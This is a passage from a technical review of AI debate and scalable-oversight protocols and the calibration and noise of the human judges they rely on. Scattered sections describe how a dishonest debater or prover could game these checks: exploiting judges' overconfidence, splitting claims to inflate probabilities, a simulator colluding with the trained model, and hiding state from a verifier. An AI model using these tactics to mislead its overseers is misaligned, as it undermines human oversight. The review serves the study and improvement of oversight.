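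Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they are concerned only with systematic ones. Their argument requires a limit on how far human judgments systematically differ from reality, and another on how far the simulated judge systematically differs from real people.

For the first limit, they suggest trial debates and comparisons with known answers in fields such as mathematics. They acknowledge that good results there may not carry over to questions without known answers, that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is unclear how low the error has to be. For the second, they mainly worry that the simulating model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Because the simulator doesn't need to be superhuman, developers could test whether it is capable of such deception.

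They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. To reduce the problem, they exclude questions involving value judgments and suggest letting debaters block types of claims that people tend to get wrong. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* proposes research on improving the judgments themselves, for example by giving more weight to confident raters. In the lease example, suppose the 80 mistaken raters out of 100 each think the repainting clause is 55% likely to bind, while the other 20 say 5%. The average is 45%, which favors the correct answer even though most raters are wrong. This works only if the mistaken raters are less confident than the correct ones.

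### Protocols since 2025

The single-prover proofs of Chen and colleagues avoid the million-question problem by counting errors only among the questions a plan asks. With ε = 10%, a plan that asks 1,000 questions must give the same result even when up to 100 answers change.

The prover commits to all 1,000 answers before the verifier spot-checks them. If the prover's result is false, more than 100 of its answers must differ from the judge's. Eleven random checks then find a difference with probability at least 1 − 0.9^11, or about 69%. These checks compare the prover's answers with the judge's, not with the truth. If the judge is wrong on 300 of the plan's questions, the result may be false, and the prover can pass every check by repeating the judge's mistakes.

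The plan is fixed in advance, so the prover has less freedom to steer the judge towards difficult questions. Chen and colleagues suggest making plans more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Of the two, only rephrasing could help with a tone bias that everyone shares.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of checking more efficient with a method related to Irving's snapshot. The verifier returns the prover to a saved state before each question, so the prover's answers can't depend on questions asked since that state was saved. In an experiment with an image classifier as the oracle, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, even for computations with up to 67 million. The experiment measured efficiency and treated the classifier's answers as correct. The method fails if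 the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

The protocol of Li and colleagues, which rejects arguments with too high a ρ, still relies on the judge to answer the last question correctly. The judge's mistakes reduce A's margin. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion and the limit on ρ is 4. Overturning the majority takes 17 errors, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, and the protocol allows the argument. If the judge wrongly rejects five of the papers, A can safely claim only 61. It then takes 12 errors to overturn the majority, ρ rises to about 5.1, and A loses even though its conclusion is true.

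Zhang and colleagues allow the human to make mistakes when checking. They use two error rates for each round of a conversation between a person and a model: how often a check would pass a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Because the model's answers can influence what the person asks next, the limits on these errors have to hold after every possible conversation up to that point. This requirement removes the need to choose between natural and induced questions, but it is much harder to establish by experiment, because researchers would have to show that people remain reliable even on the questions a model trying to mislead them would lead them to ask.

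## Experiments in which people judged debates in percentages

In the protocols described so far, people only answer yes or no. In experiments, human judges usually also say how confident they are. Researchers can then reward a debater according to the judge's confidence in its side, but this works badly if only 60% of the claims that judges rate as 80% likely are true.

### Scoring a percentage

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the correct answer into points. Under the log score, a judge receives log₂ p points, where p is the probability they gave to the correct answer. Being certain of the right answer scores 0, saying 50% scores −1, and giving the right answer 20% scores −2.32. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

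Suppose a judge believes that an answer is 60% likely to be correct. The table gives their expected score for each probability they might state. The last column uses a simpler rule, in which the score is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer.

| Stated probability | Log score | Brier score | Simple payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | −0.97 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
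| 80% | −1.12 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Under the simple payment, the judge does best by claiming to be certain. Under the other two rules, the honest 60% is best. For a belief p and a stated probability q, the average Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The judge can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p. Rules with this property are called strictly proper. They give people a reason to state their real belief, but that belief may be wrong. A judge who feels 80% sure but is right 60% of the time will honestly say 80% and lose points.

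### What overconfidence does to the debaters' rewards

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University gave each debater a log score too, based on the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Suppose a judge is right in 60% of debates. If the judge says 60% each time, the favoured debater scores −0.74 and the other −1.32, a difference of 0.58. If the judge says 80%, the scores are −0.32 and −2.32, and the difference grows to 2.00. The honest debater still does better on average, because the judge favours it more often. But in the 40% of debates where the judge is wrong, the dishonest debater's advantage is more than three times what it would be if the judge said 60%.

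The damage is worse if dishonest arguments make the judge more overconfident than honest ones do. Suppose the judge still sides with the honest debater 60% of the time, but says 60% in those debates and 80% when the dishonest debater wins. If each debater's reward is simply the judge's percentage for its side, the dishonest debater averages

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%,

and the honest one gets 44%. Lying now pays better, although a reward based only on who won would still favour honesty. The log score doesn't fix this, since the dishonest debater averages −0.92 and the honest one −1.37.

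When a calibrated judge gives one of two answers a probability of p, the correct answer receives an average probability of p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half.

Rewarding debaters with the log score also makes the game no longer zero-sum, because their two rewards add up to −2 if the judge ends at 50% and to −2.64 if the judge ends at 80%. Two copies of a model could both gain, on average, by leaving the judge undecided.

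### Market making

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a variant of debate that trains a model to predict the judge's percentage:

1. A model M predicts the probability a person will give to a claim at the end of the procedure.
2. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument to move the person as far as possible from that prediction.
3. M takes the argument into account and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until M's predictions stop changing.
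4. The person's final probability, given all the arguments, becomes the target for training M. Developers then keep M and discard the adversary.

For example, M might predict that a person will end up 70% sure that the lease's repainting clause binds the tenant. The adversary points out that the tenant never initialled the page, which lowers the person's confidence to 40%. It then finds a sentence elsewhere in the lease under which pages without initials still apply, which raises the person's confidence to 65%. If no further argument changes the person's mind, M learns to answer 65% from the start.

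The name comes from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A trader who buys shares at 50 cents and then raises the event's probability to 80% makes an average profit of 60 cents per dollar spent. The adversary is like this trader, and M's prediction is like the price. A prediction that no adversary can profitably move should reflect the person's view after hearing every argument.

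M's training depends entirely on the person's number, because nothing in the procedure compares that number with the truth. If a person says 80% about claims that are true 60% of the time, M learns to output 80%. If the same person would say 75% one day and 55% the next, M can at best predict something in between. Hubinger acknowledges that the procedure could settle on an answer supported by false arguments that people find more convincing than true ones, but he hopes that cross-examination would help. The adversary also has to optimize only for the reward from its next argument, because otherwise it could split one piece of information into many small pieces and collect a reward for each.

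A commenter on the post pointed out that a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while the person in market making has to reach the right conclusion. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the person can add only two numbers at a time. Two debaters who disagree about the total must also disagree about the sum of at least one half of the list, and after ten such steps the judge has a single number to check. In market making, the person has to add up the whole list or trust M's totals for parts of it.

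*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and contrasts it with methods that rely on subjective judgment. Hubinger's version of market making does rely on subjective judgment, because the market predicts one person's judgment.

### Four experiments with human judges

Four sets of experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser defends the wrong answer about half the time.

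Michael and colleagues used difficult questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection, with language models as debaters. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge 121 claims about COVID-19. María Victoria Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological discoveries.

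| Experiment | Debaters | People judging debates | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly from a university debate team | 19 | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | from the same 19 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 21 | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 51 | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92 | 57.6% | 48.8% |

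The accuracies in different rows aren't comparable, because the questions and judges differ. Debate beats consultancy in every row except the one with GPT-4, where the two-point difference could easily be chance. Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies where GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person did.

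### The New York University debates

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions between February and August 2023. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, and in each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. Judges stated a probability at the start and after every round, and the debaters could see these probabilities. Judges decided when to end the session.

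This is the only one of the four studies known to have scored judges with a strictly proper rule. Judges received the log score minus 0.05 for each extra round, and the screen showed what they would score if each answer turned out to be right. Their hourly pay didn't depend on the score, but the researchers ranked them by average score on a leaderboard and asked them to maximize that average. A leaderboard is a weaker incentive for honesty than a payment per point, because someone who only wants to finish first may do better by exaggerating their confidence and hoping to get lucky.

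Judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand, and in 91% of debates they sensibly started between 45% and 55%. By the end, they were often too sure. When judges in the human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. A judge who says 99% and is right 88% of the time scores −0.81 on average, compared with −0.53 for an equally accurate judge who says 88%.

Mistakes like these lowered the average scores. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, −1.24 in human consultancies, and −1.20 and −1.16 in debates and consultancies with GPT-4. They would have scored −1 by saying 50% at the start and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds lowered these averages, but without it the last three would still be close to −1. The judges could often pick the right answer, but their percentages scored little or no better than a constant 50%. A judge who was right 78% of the time and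 always said 78% would average −0.76 before the penalty.

Michael and colleagues also measured expected calibration error. They grouped final judgments into ranges ten percentage points wide, compared average confidence with accuracy in each range, and averaged the differences. The error was 0.11 for human debates and 0.16 or 0.17 in the other three conditions. Because the samples are small, even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an error of around 0.06 in 154 debates if the judgments were spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

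Judges were overconfident mainly when their confidence was above 90%, and this happened in all four conditions. Below 90%, judges of human debates tended to be underconfident. They also ended debates too early. In a third of the human debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the other debater had no chance to reply.

### Debates between language models

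Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The judges spent more than 1,000 hours on the task. Without help, people answered 60% of the questions correctly. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy at every confidence threshold, and they were also better calibrated.

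The COVID-19 study needs a more careful reading, because its abstract describes three differences between debate and consultancy as improvements in accuracy. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. These judges said whether a claim was true and gave their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after three rounds of argument. They completed 448 consultancies and 448 debates.

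| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy | Difference in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The abstract's figures of 10%, 15.2% and 4.7% are in the last column. They don't show how much people improved during a debate, which was about seven points in both groups. Debate seems to help mainstream judges more only because consultancy made their judgments worse and sceptics' judgments better. Mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics could be chance (p = 0.2).

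The order of the experiment may also have favoured debate. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them to judge debates, based on how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they had explained their reasoning. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with more practice.

The average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debate and much worse after consultancy. They were most overconfident when their stated confidence was above 80%.

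The judges' confidence ratings may not have been probabilities. A person who has no idea which of two answers is right should say 50%, but may well choose 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. Going by the published rates at which judges changed their answers, those who started a debate with a confidence of 40 or less were already right about 57% of the time. Part of the Brier score may therefore reflect how people read the scale rather than how well they judge their own accuracy.

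### One debate per judge

Carro and colleagues used a similar scale, from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". They recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses across five conditions. Each person read one finished debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants earned an average of £16.93 an hour for these debates and £11.48 for consultancy.

Before the debate, 41.3% of the 92 judges chose the correct statement. This was worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the false statements were plausible and the researchers had included roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs about the general topic. Afterwards 57.6%, or 53 people, were correct. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final result is not clearly better than chance, since if all 92 had guessed, there would have been about a 9% chance that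 at least 53 were correct.

Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after debate. It rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73, even though accuracy fell slightly. If we read these numbers as percentages, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 17 points to 10 after debate and grew from 6 to 25 after consultancy.

Higher confidence did go with higher accuracy. Carro and colleagues combined these judges with those who went on to discuss the debate in groups, and 61.3% of them all were right after reading the debate. Among those with a confidence of at least 85, just over a quarter of the total, 75% were right. Confidence is therefore useful for deciding which judgments to check again, but someone who reads 85 as a probability would trust these judges too much.

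The researchers also sorted judges into 72 groups of three afterwards and combined their answers. A simple majority vote was right in 62.5% of the groups and a vote weighted by confidence in 65.3%, a difference of only two groups.

Discussion made people more confident but not more accurate. In the condition where people talked in small groups after reading the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 71 by the end.

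### Whether a judge would give the same number again

None of these experiments measured how much one person's percentage varies when nothing else changes. Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story, because a second debate would have revealed more of the plot. They sometimes held several debates on the same question, and the judges' correctness varied about as much among those debates as it did overall. But these debates had different judges and arguments, so they don't show how consistent any one judge was.

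In the other studies, judges gave a number before and after hearing arguments, and some would have changed their answers anyway. This matters most for Carro and colleagues, whose judges were initially right less than half the time, so random second guesses would have raised their accuracy. Random guessing can't explain the whole effect, because it would produce about seven changes from wrong to right for every five from right to wrong, whereas 19 judges changed from wrong to right and only four from right to wrong. A group that answered twice without reading any arguments would have shown how much of the remaining change was noise.

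Repeated judgments also matter when a judge's percentages are used as rewards. If a judge says 80% in one debate and 65% in another, the debater in the first may have argued better, or the judge's answers may just vary by that much. Studies of judgment outside debate have measured this variation directly.

### Whether calibration survives training

The debaters in these experiments had not trained on the judges' percentages. The New York University debaters were trying to win and discussed their tactics in regular feedback sessions, but they were people with only a few months of practice. Khan and colleagues optimized their models more directly, by generating 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the most persuasive, without feedback from the human judges. Rahman and colleagues, like Carro and colleagues, only gave their models instructions.

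Training debaters can make an unchanged judge less calibrated as well as less accurate. Suppose a judge says 80% in two equally common kinds of debate. In one, the winning side has strong quotations and is right 95% of the time. In the other, it has a confident tone and is right 65% of the time. The average is 80%, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. If training then teaches debaters to rely on tone, the judge will still say 80% but be right only 65% of the time.

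Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so their results describe average cases rather than the worst claims a debater could find. Michael and colleagues suggest training debaters against a model of the judge, collecting new human judgments as the debaters improve, and having people try to break the system. This would show whether human judges stay calibrated, if the new judgments include questions with known answers.

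## How calibrated and repeatable human probability judgments are

Psychologists have studied how well people's stated probabilities match the facts and how much those probabilities vary, mostly using general-knowledge questions and forecasts of world events. These results apply directly to market making and to debates scored in percentages. The random-answer protocol depends instead on how often the judge gives each answer, which requires separate evidence.

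### Confidence and difficulty

In a typical calibration experiment, people answer a question such as whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, then state the probability that they are right. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviewed the experiments up to 1980. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of the US Navy project that included this review, gives a typical result in which people's confidence averages 80% but only 65% of their answers are correct. As stated confidence rises from 50% to 100%, accuracy might rise only from 50% to 80%.

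Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and largely disappears on easy ones. This is a bad sign for debate, which is meant for questions that people find hard to answer alone. The worst errors come at the top of the probability scale, where people who say they are certain may be right only 80% of the time. The judges in the New York University debates were also most overconfident at that end of the scale.

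Raising the stakes, warning people about overconfidence and explaining the task at length all failed to reduce it. Asking about future events made almost no difference once the questions were equally hard. Intensive training with personal feedback did help, as did asking people why their preferred answer might be wrong, which is roughly what an opposing debater does for a judge. In one experiment, adding a second possible answer to a question reduced overconfidence, but people in another condition who had to give reasons both for and against their answers did no better.

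Knowing about overconfidence corrects only some errors in confidence judgments. Perceptronics reports a test in which 8 academic experts on confidence judgments, 15 people trained a year earlier and 12 untrained people answered 500 general-knowledge questions. The experts' average confidence was slightly below their accuracy, so they had corrected their overall overconfidence, but they were no better than untrained people at telling which of their answers were more likely to be right.

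Lowering every confidence rating by the same amount can make a judge's errors cancel on average, but the judge will still be overconfident where confidence is highest. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 80% as confidence goes from 50% to 100%, and the judge subtracts 12 points from each rating. The judge will now say 58% about answers that are right 62% of the time, and 88% about answers that are right 80% of the time.

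Calibration training does not always carry over to new tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. About a third of their participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

### What forecasting tournaments achieved

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its forecasters were much better calibrated than the people in most laboratory studies. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions from the first three years. On average the forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and it happened 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by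 2.1 percentage points. An earlier review had estimated overconfidence at about nine points.

The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability.

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
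| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training mostly worked by making people less confident, while teams mostly made them more accurate. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years. More time in the forecasting tournament did not improve calibration, and forecasters who rated themselves as experts on a question were not reliably more accurate.

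Selecting forecasters by past performance also helped. Each year the project labelled the top 2% of performers superforecasters, and they generally stayed ahead in later years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers 743 participants and 199 events, likewise found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over two years. Developers could therefore choose judges by their past scores if they have enough questions with known answers. The average forecaster answered 65 questions, and at that number luck alone gives a score a standard error of about six points. Reducing that to one point would take around 2,300 questions.

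Forecasters who were well calibrated on average were still overconfident at the extremes. They said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in only 84% of those. At 95% confidence they were right 90% of the time. This overconfidence is a serious problem for long arguments in which every step must hold, because the judge has to be almost certain of each step.

### Judges who never learn the answer

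The forecasters had advantages that a debate judge may lack. They volunteered, many spent several hours a week on research, and they received regular scores as events settled the questions. If people use debate for questions that nobody can check, the judge gets no such feedback.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that a judge whose probabilities are perfectly consistent can always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next judgment. Without this feedback, the judge can expect to be calibrated only if the events are independent. Suppose a judge without feedback gives 80% to each of 100 claims that are all true if one dataset is sound and all false if it isn't. The judge will look badly calibrated either way, even though 80% may have been reasonable for each claim.

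Another option is to correct the judge's numbers afterwards, replacing each stated probability with the share of past claims given that probability that turned out true. *A Cautionary Note on Global Recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) reports a mathematical result that casts doubt on this method. One difficulty is that the corrected probabilities may not add up to 100%. If past data turn 80% into 65% and 10% into 15%, a judge's probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% for three rival explanations become 65%, 15% and 15%, which add up to 95%.

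### How much precision a percentage carries

People usually give probabilities in round numbers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) examined 888,328 forecasts from the same tournament, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions. Of the forecasts, 49% were multiples of ten percentage points and another 25% were multiples of five.

To test whether the finer distinctions made the forecasts more accurate, Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into equal ranges, moved each forecast to the middle of its range and recalculated the Brier scores. The last three columns give the average increase in error.

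| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

A few questions inflate the superforecasters' averages. On the median question, rounding forecasts to seven ranges increased their error by 10.2%. By a cautious test, the average superforecaster could meaningfully use about 11 ranges, each nine points wide. A skilled forecaster's choice between 60% and 70% therefore carries information that a yes-or-no answer would lose.

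Rounding sometimes helped ordinary forecasters. Moving their most extreme forecasts, those below 14% or above 86%, to the middle of those ranges improved the median log score by 7.5%. They lost more by overstating their certainty than they gained from fine distinctions near 0% and 100%.

Results from a tournament of this size cannot show whether anyone is accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, because errors that small barely change the Brier score. An error of ten points adds 0.01, while an error of a sixth of a point, the margin that the random-answer protocol allows when K = 1, adds about 0.000003.

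### Asking the same person again

Two studies from October 2026 compare people's answers to the same questions asked twice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses a US survey of 3,712 people interviewed in 2007 and again in 2009. Both times, they chose which of four levels of financial risk they were willing to take. In 2009, 41% gave a different answer than in 2007, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47. Some people had probably changed their minds because of the 2008 financial crisis.

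*Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) compared people's patterns of answers to reasoning problems on a test and a retest. Each person's second set of answers resembled their own first set more than it resembled other people's, but this similarity explained only a small part of the variation.

Neither study asked for probabilities. An experiment in Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, allows a rough estimate for those. They asked 83 people how likely it was that a random day in Ireland would be cloudy, cold, "cloudy and cold", "cloudy or cold", and so on for 12 pairs of weather conditions. Probability theory requires that

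P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Across 996 sets of answers, this sum averaged close to zero (0.66 points on a 100-point scale), with a standard deviation of 27.1 points. If the deviations come only from independent noise of equal size in the four answers, the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 27.1/2, or about 13.6 points. Two answers by the same person to the same question would then differ by around 15 points on average, for example 80% and 65%.

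This estimate is for weather questions answered in one session. It is too high if people's underlying beliefs break the rule, and too low for judges whose opinions drift over weeks. If it is about right for debates, it takes around 57 independent judgments of each of two arguments to find out whether one persuades a judge five points more than the other. A training run contains many debates, so this kind of noise mainly slows learning.

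### How noise becomes bias

Random variation in a person's thinking can itself produce a systematic error. In the model of Costello and Watts, called probability theory plus noise, people estimate how likely something is by counting cases in memory. Each time they consult a memory, there is a small chance d that they misread it. If the correct probability is P, the average estimate is

P + d − 2dP.

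If a person remembers 100 days, 90 of them cloudy, and misreads each day with probability d = 10%, then on average they misread 9 cloudy days as clear and 1 clear day as cloudy. They count 81 + 1 = 82 cloudy days, so their average answer is 82% instead of 90%. A true 10% becomes 18%, and 50% stays the same. Averaging the person's repeated answers gives a more precise estimate of 82%, not of 90%.

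Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, interpret the same pull towards the middle as a sensible adjustment. In their model, people recall or imagine a small number of cases, N, and then allow for how few they have. If the event happens in x of them, the estimate is

(x + β) / (N + 2β),

where β says how strongly the person leans towards 50% before seeing any cases. Someone who imagines one throw at a coconut, and sees it hit, would say 100% if they simply counted. With β = 1 they say (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%. Zhu and colleagues note that Jacob Bernoulli thought it took more than 25,000 samples to be practically certain of a probability to within two points, and nobody imagines that many throws.

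The two models make the same average predictions for single events and for simple combinations with "and" or "or". For example, eight samples with β = 1 have the same average effect as d = 1/10, so 90% again becomes 82%. Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments and found that the Bayesian sampler predicted people's average answers better, including their answers about conditional probabilities, where the models differ. The number of samples people are assumed to draw determines which model better fits the spread of individual answers.

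The models also make different predictions about how much repeated answers vary. With eight memories and d = 10%, the noise model of Costello and Watts gives a standard deviation of 10.6 points for every event. With eight samples and β = 1, the Bayesian sampler gives 14.1 points when the true probability is 50%, 8.5 when it is 90% and 2.8 when it is 99%. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) credits Sundh and colleagues (2023) with the sampler's prediction that repeated answers vary most in the middle of the scale. If this prediction holds, a judge's answers are least repeatable in close debates.

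Noise can make people too cautious, but it can also produce the overconfidence that calibration studies find. Suppose a judge has no idea which of two answers is right, but noise with a standard deviation of 13.6 percentage points makes the judge lean one way or the other. The judge picks the answer that seems more likely and reports an average confidence of 61%, but is right only half the time. On a very easy question there is little room for overconfidence, so noise mostly pulls judgments towards 50% and makes the judge too cautious. Noise could therefore account for some of the overconfidence on hard questions, and averaging several judgments before choosing an answer would reduce that part.

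### Splitting a claim into parts

The wording of a claim also affects the probability people give it. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Replacing a general description with a list of cases, called unpacking, tends to raise its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it. For example, people may think it more likely that someone is "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer" than that the person is a lawyer, although the two mean the same thing. Brenner and Koehler model the effect by adding up the support from each listed case.

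When people judge several exclusive possibilities separately, their answers tend to add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. In the original version of support theory, the judged probabilities of a claim and its direct opposite add up to 100%. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%. Listing the specific cases that a possibility includes can raise its judged probability, but as Zhu and colleagues explain, listing rare cases can lower it, perhaps because people then search their memories for examples that are hard to find.

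In the noise model of Costello and Watts, splitting a claim into n exclusive parts and asking about each one separately adds (n − 1)d to the total probability. Suppose a drug has four possible serious side effects, each with a 5% chance and no two occurring together, so the chance of a serious side effect is 20%. With d = 10%, an average judge gives 26% for the whole claim but 14% for each side effect when asked separately, which adds up to 56%. With ten side effects of 2% each, the total would be 116%.

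In a debate that adds up such numbers, a debater arguing that the drug is dangerous should list the side effects one by one, and the opponent should ask a single question about all of them together. Whoever chooses how to divide the question can move the result by 30 points without saying anything false.

Prover-estimator debate gives the prover this choice. An estimator that learned from human judgments could show the same pattern. If it gave the main claim 26% and then gave a joint distribution in which the four side effects added up to 56%, the prover could say "too low" and gain 0.30 × 1/16, or about 0.019, at the first split of the two-round debate described earlier. That is more than the 1/64, or about 0.016, guaranteed to an honest prover.

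Yes-or-no questions can shift the result the other way. Suppose a drug has ten possible side effects, each with an independent 10% chance of occurring. A judge who must answer yes or no will sensibly say no to each, yet the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Splitting the question finely therefore helps the debater defending the drug.

Adding detail to a claim can also mislead a judge. "Cloudy and cold" can't be more likely than "cold", but in the weather experiment people rated the combination as more likely than one of its parts in 49% of their answers about such pairs. Costello and Watts also attribute this to noise, because random error will often reverse the order of two probabilities that are close together. If they are right, a debater can make this mistake more common by adding details that seem almost certain, because the true probabilities are then close.

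### How stable answer frequencies are

The random-answer protocol depends on the share of raters who say yes and on how much that share changes with the raters and the instructions. Computer scientists have collected large sets of answers about whether one sentence follows from another. Yixin Nie and colleagues built the best-known set, ChaosNLI, which has 100 answers per item, for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). For two of its three parts, they chose items on which only three of five earlier raters had agreed, so those parts can't show how often people disagree in general.

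*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the sizes of the three parts, which total 4,645 items and 464,500 answers, about 2% of the 20 million answers that the printed protocol requires for one dispute with K = 1. With 100 raters, the standard error on a 62% share is roughly 30 times the margin the protocol allows.

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, checked whether new raters give the same results. They showed people pairs of statements, such as "There was an accident on the highway" and "Traffic was worse than usual", and asked how likely the second was given the first, from 0 to 100. They collected 25 to 30 answers for each of 210 pairs, then gave 30 of the pairs to 30 new people, and to another 30 people with slightly different instructions. The new average ratings had rank correlations of 0.98 and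 0.97 with the originals, and the distributions of answers did not differ significantly.

These results are good enough for most purposes, but large shifts on single questions are still possible. If the pairs' average ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.98 still allows the two groups' averages to differ by around six points on a typical pair. With about 30 people in each group, the significance test detects a difference only when the share of answers below some point on the scale differs between the groups by at least roughly 35 percentage points. It could easily miss a difference on a question where 62% of the first group and 80% of the second rated the claim above 50.

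People also disagreed most where a vote would be closest. Kamath and colleagues found no sentence pair that raters agreed was about 50% likely. Answers varied widely on pairs with middling average ratings, usually around a single peak, and people took longer over the pairs that divided them. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the questions were hard, not because of careless answers or rival readings of the sentences. The spread also means that a middling average rating is a poor guide to what any one rater thinks.

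The shares of people at each level of a scale can change over time even when the average looks steady. In the financial survey in *Same Person, Different Advice*, the average answer rose from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 4. This average equals 1 plus the shares of people at or above the second, third and fourth levels, so those three shares rose by a total of 11 percentage points, and at least one of them rose by 3.7 points or more. That would be a small change in most surveys, but it is 22 times the margin allowed for K = 1. It also exceeds the 2.5 points allowed by the looser version of the protocol, which uses 10 in place of 150. However, the two years included a financial crisis, which makes this an extreme test.

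Pay and effort can change the share of raters who answer yes without changing anyone's beliefs. When people learn that one of two responses is correct 70% of the time, they often choose it only about 70% of the time, although always choosing it would earn more. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw a few mental samples and go with the majority. A person who draws one sample chooses the better response 70% of the time. With three samples the figure is 78%, and with nine it is 90%. Experiments show that higher rewards bring people closer to always choosing the better response. If raters judge claims in the same way, a company that raises their pay could shift an answer's frequency by eight points or more, and the predictions its debaters learned under the old rate would be wrong.

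Testing for such effects at the required precision would also be expensive. Researchers could compare two rates of pay or two sets of instructions by asking 10,000 people the same question under each condition. The measured difference between the two groups' shares would still have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, four times the margin for K = 1.

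## Language models as predictors of human answers and as estimators

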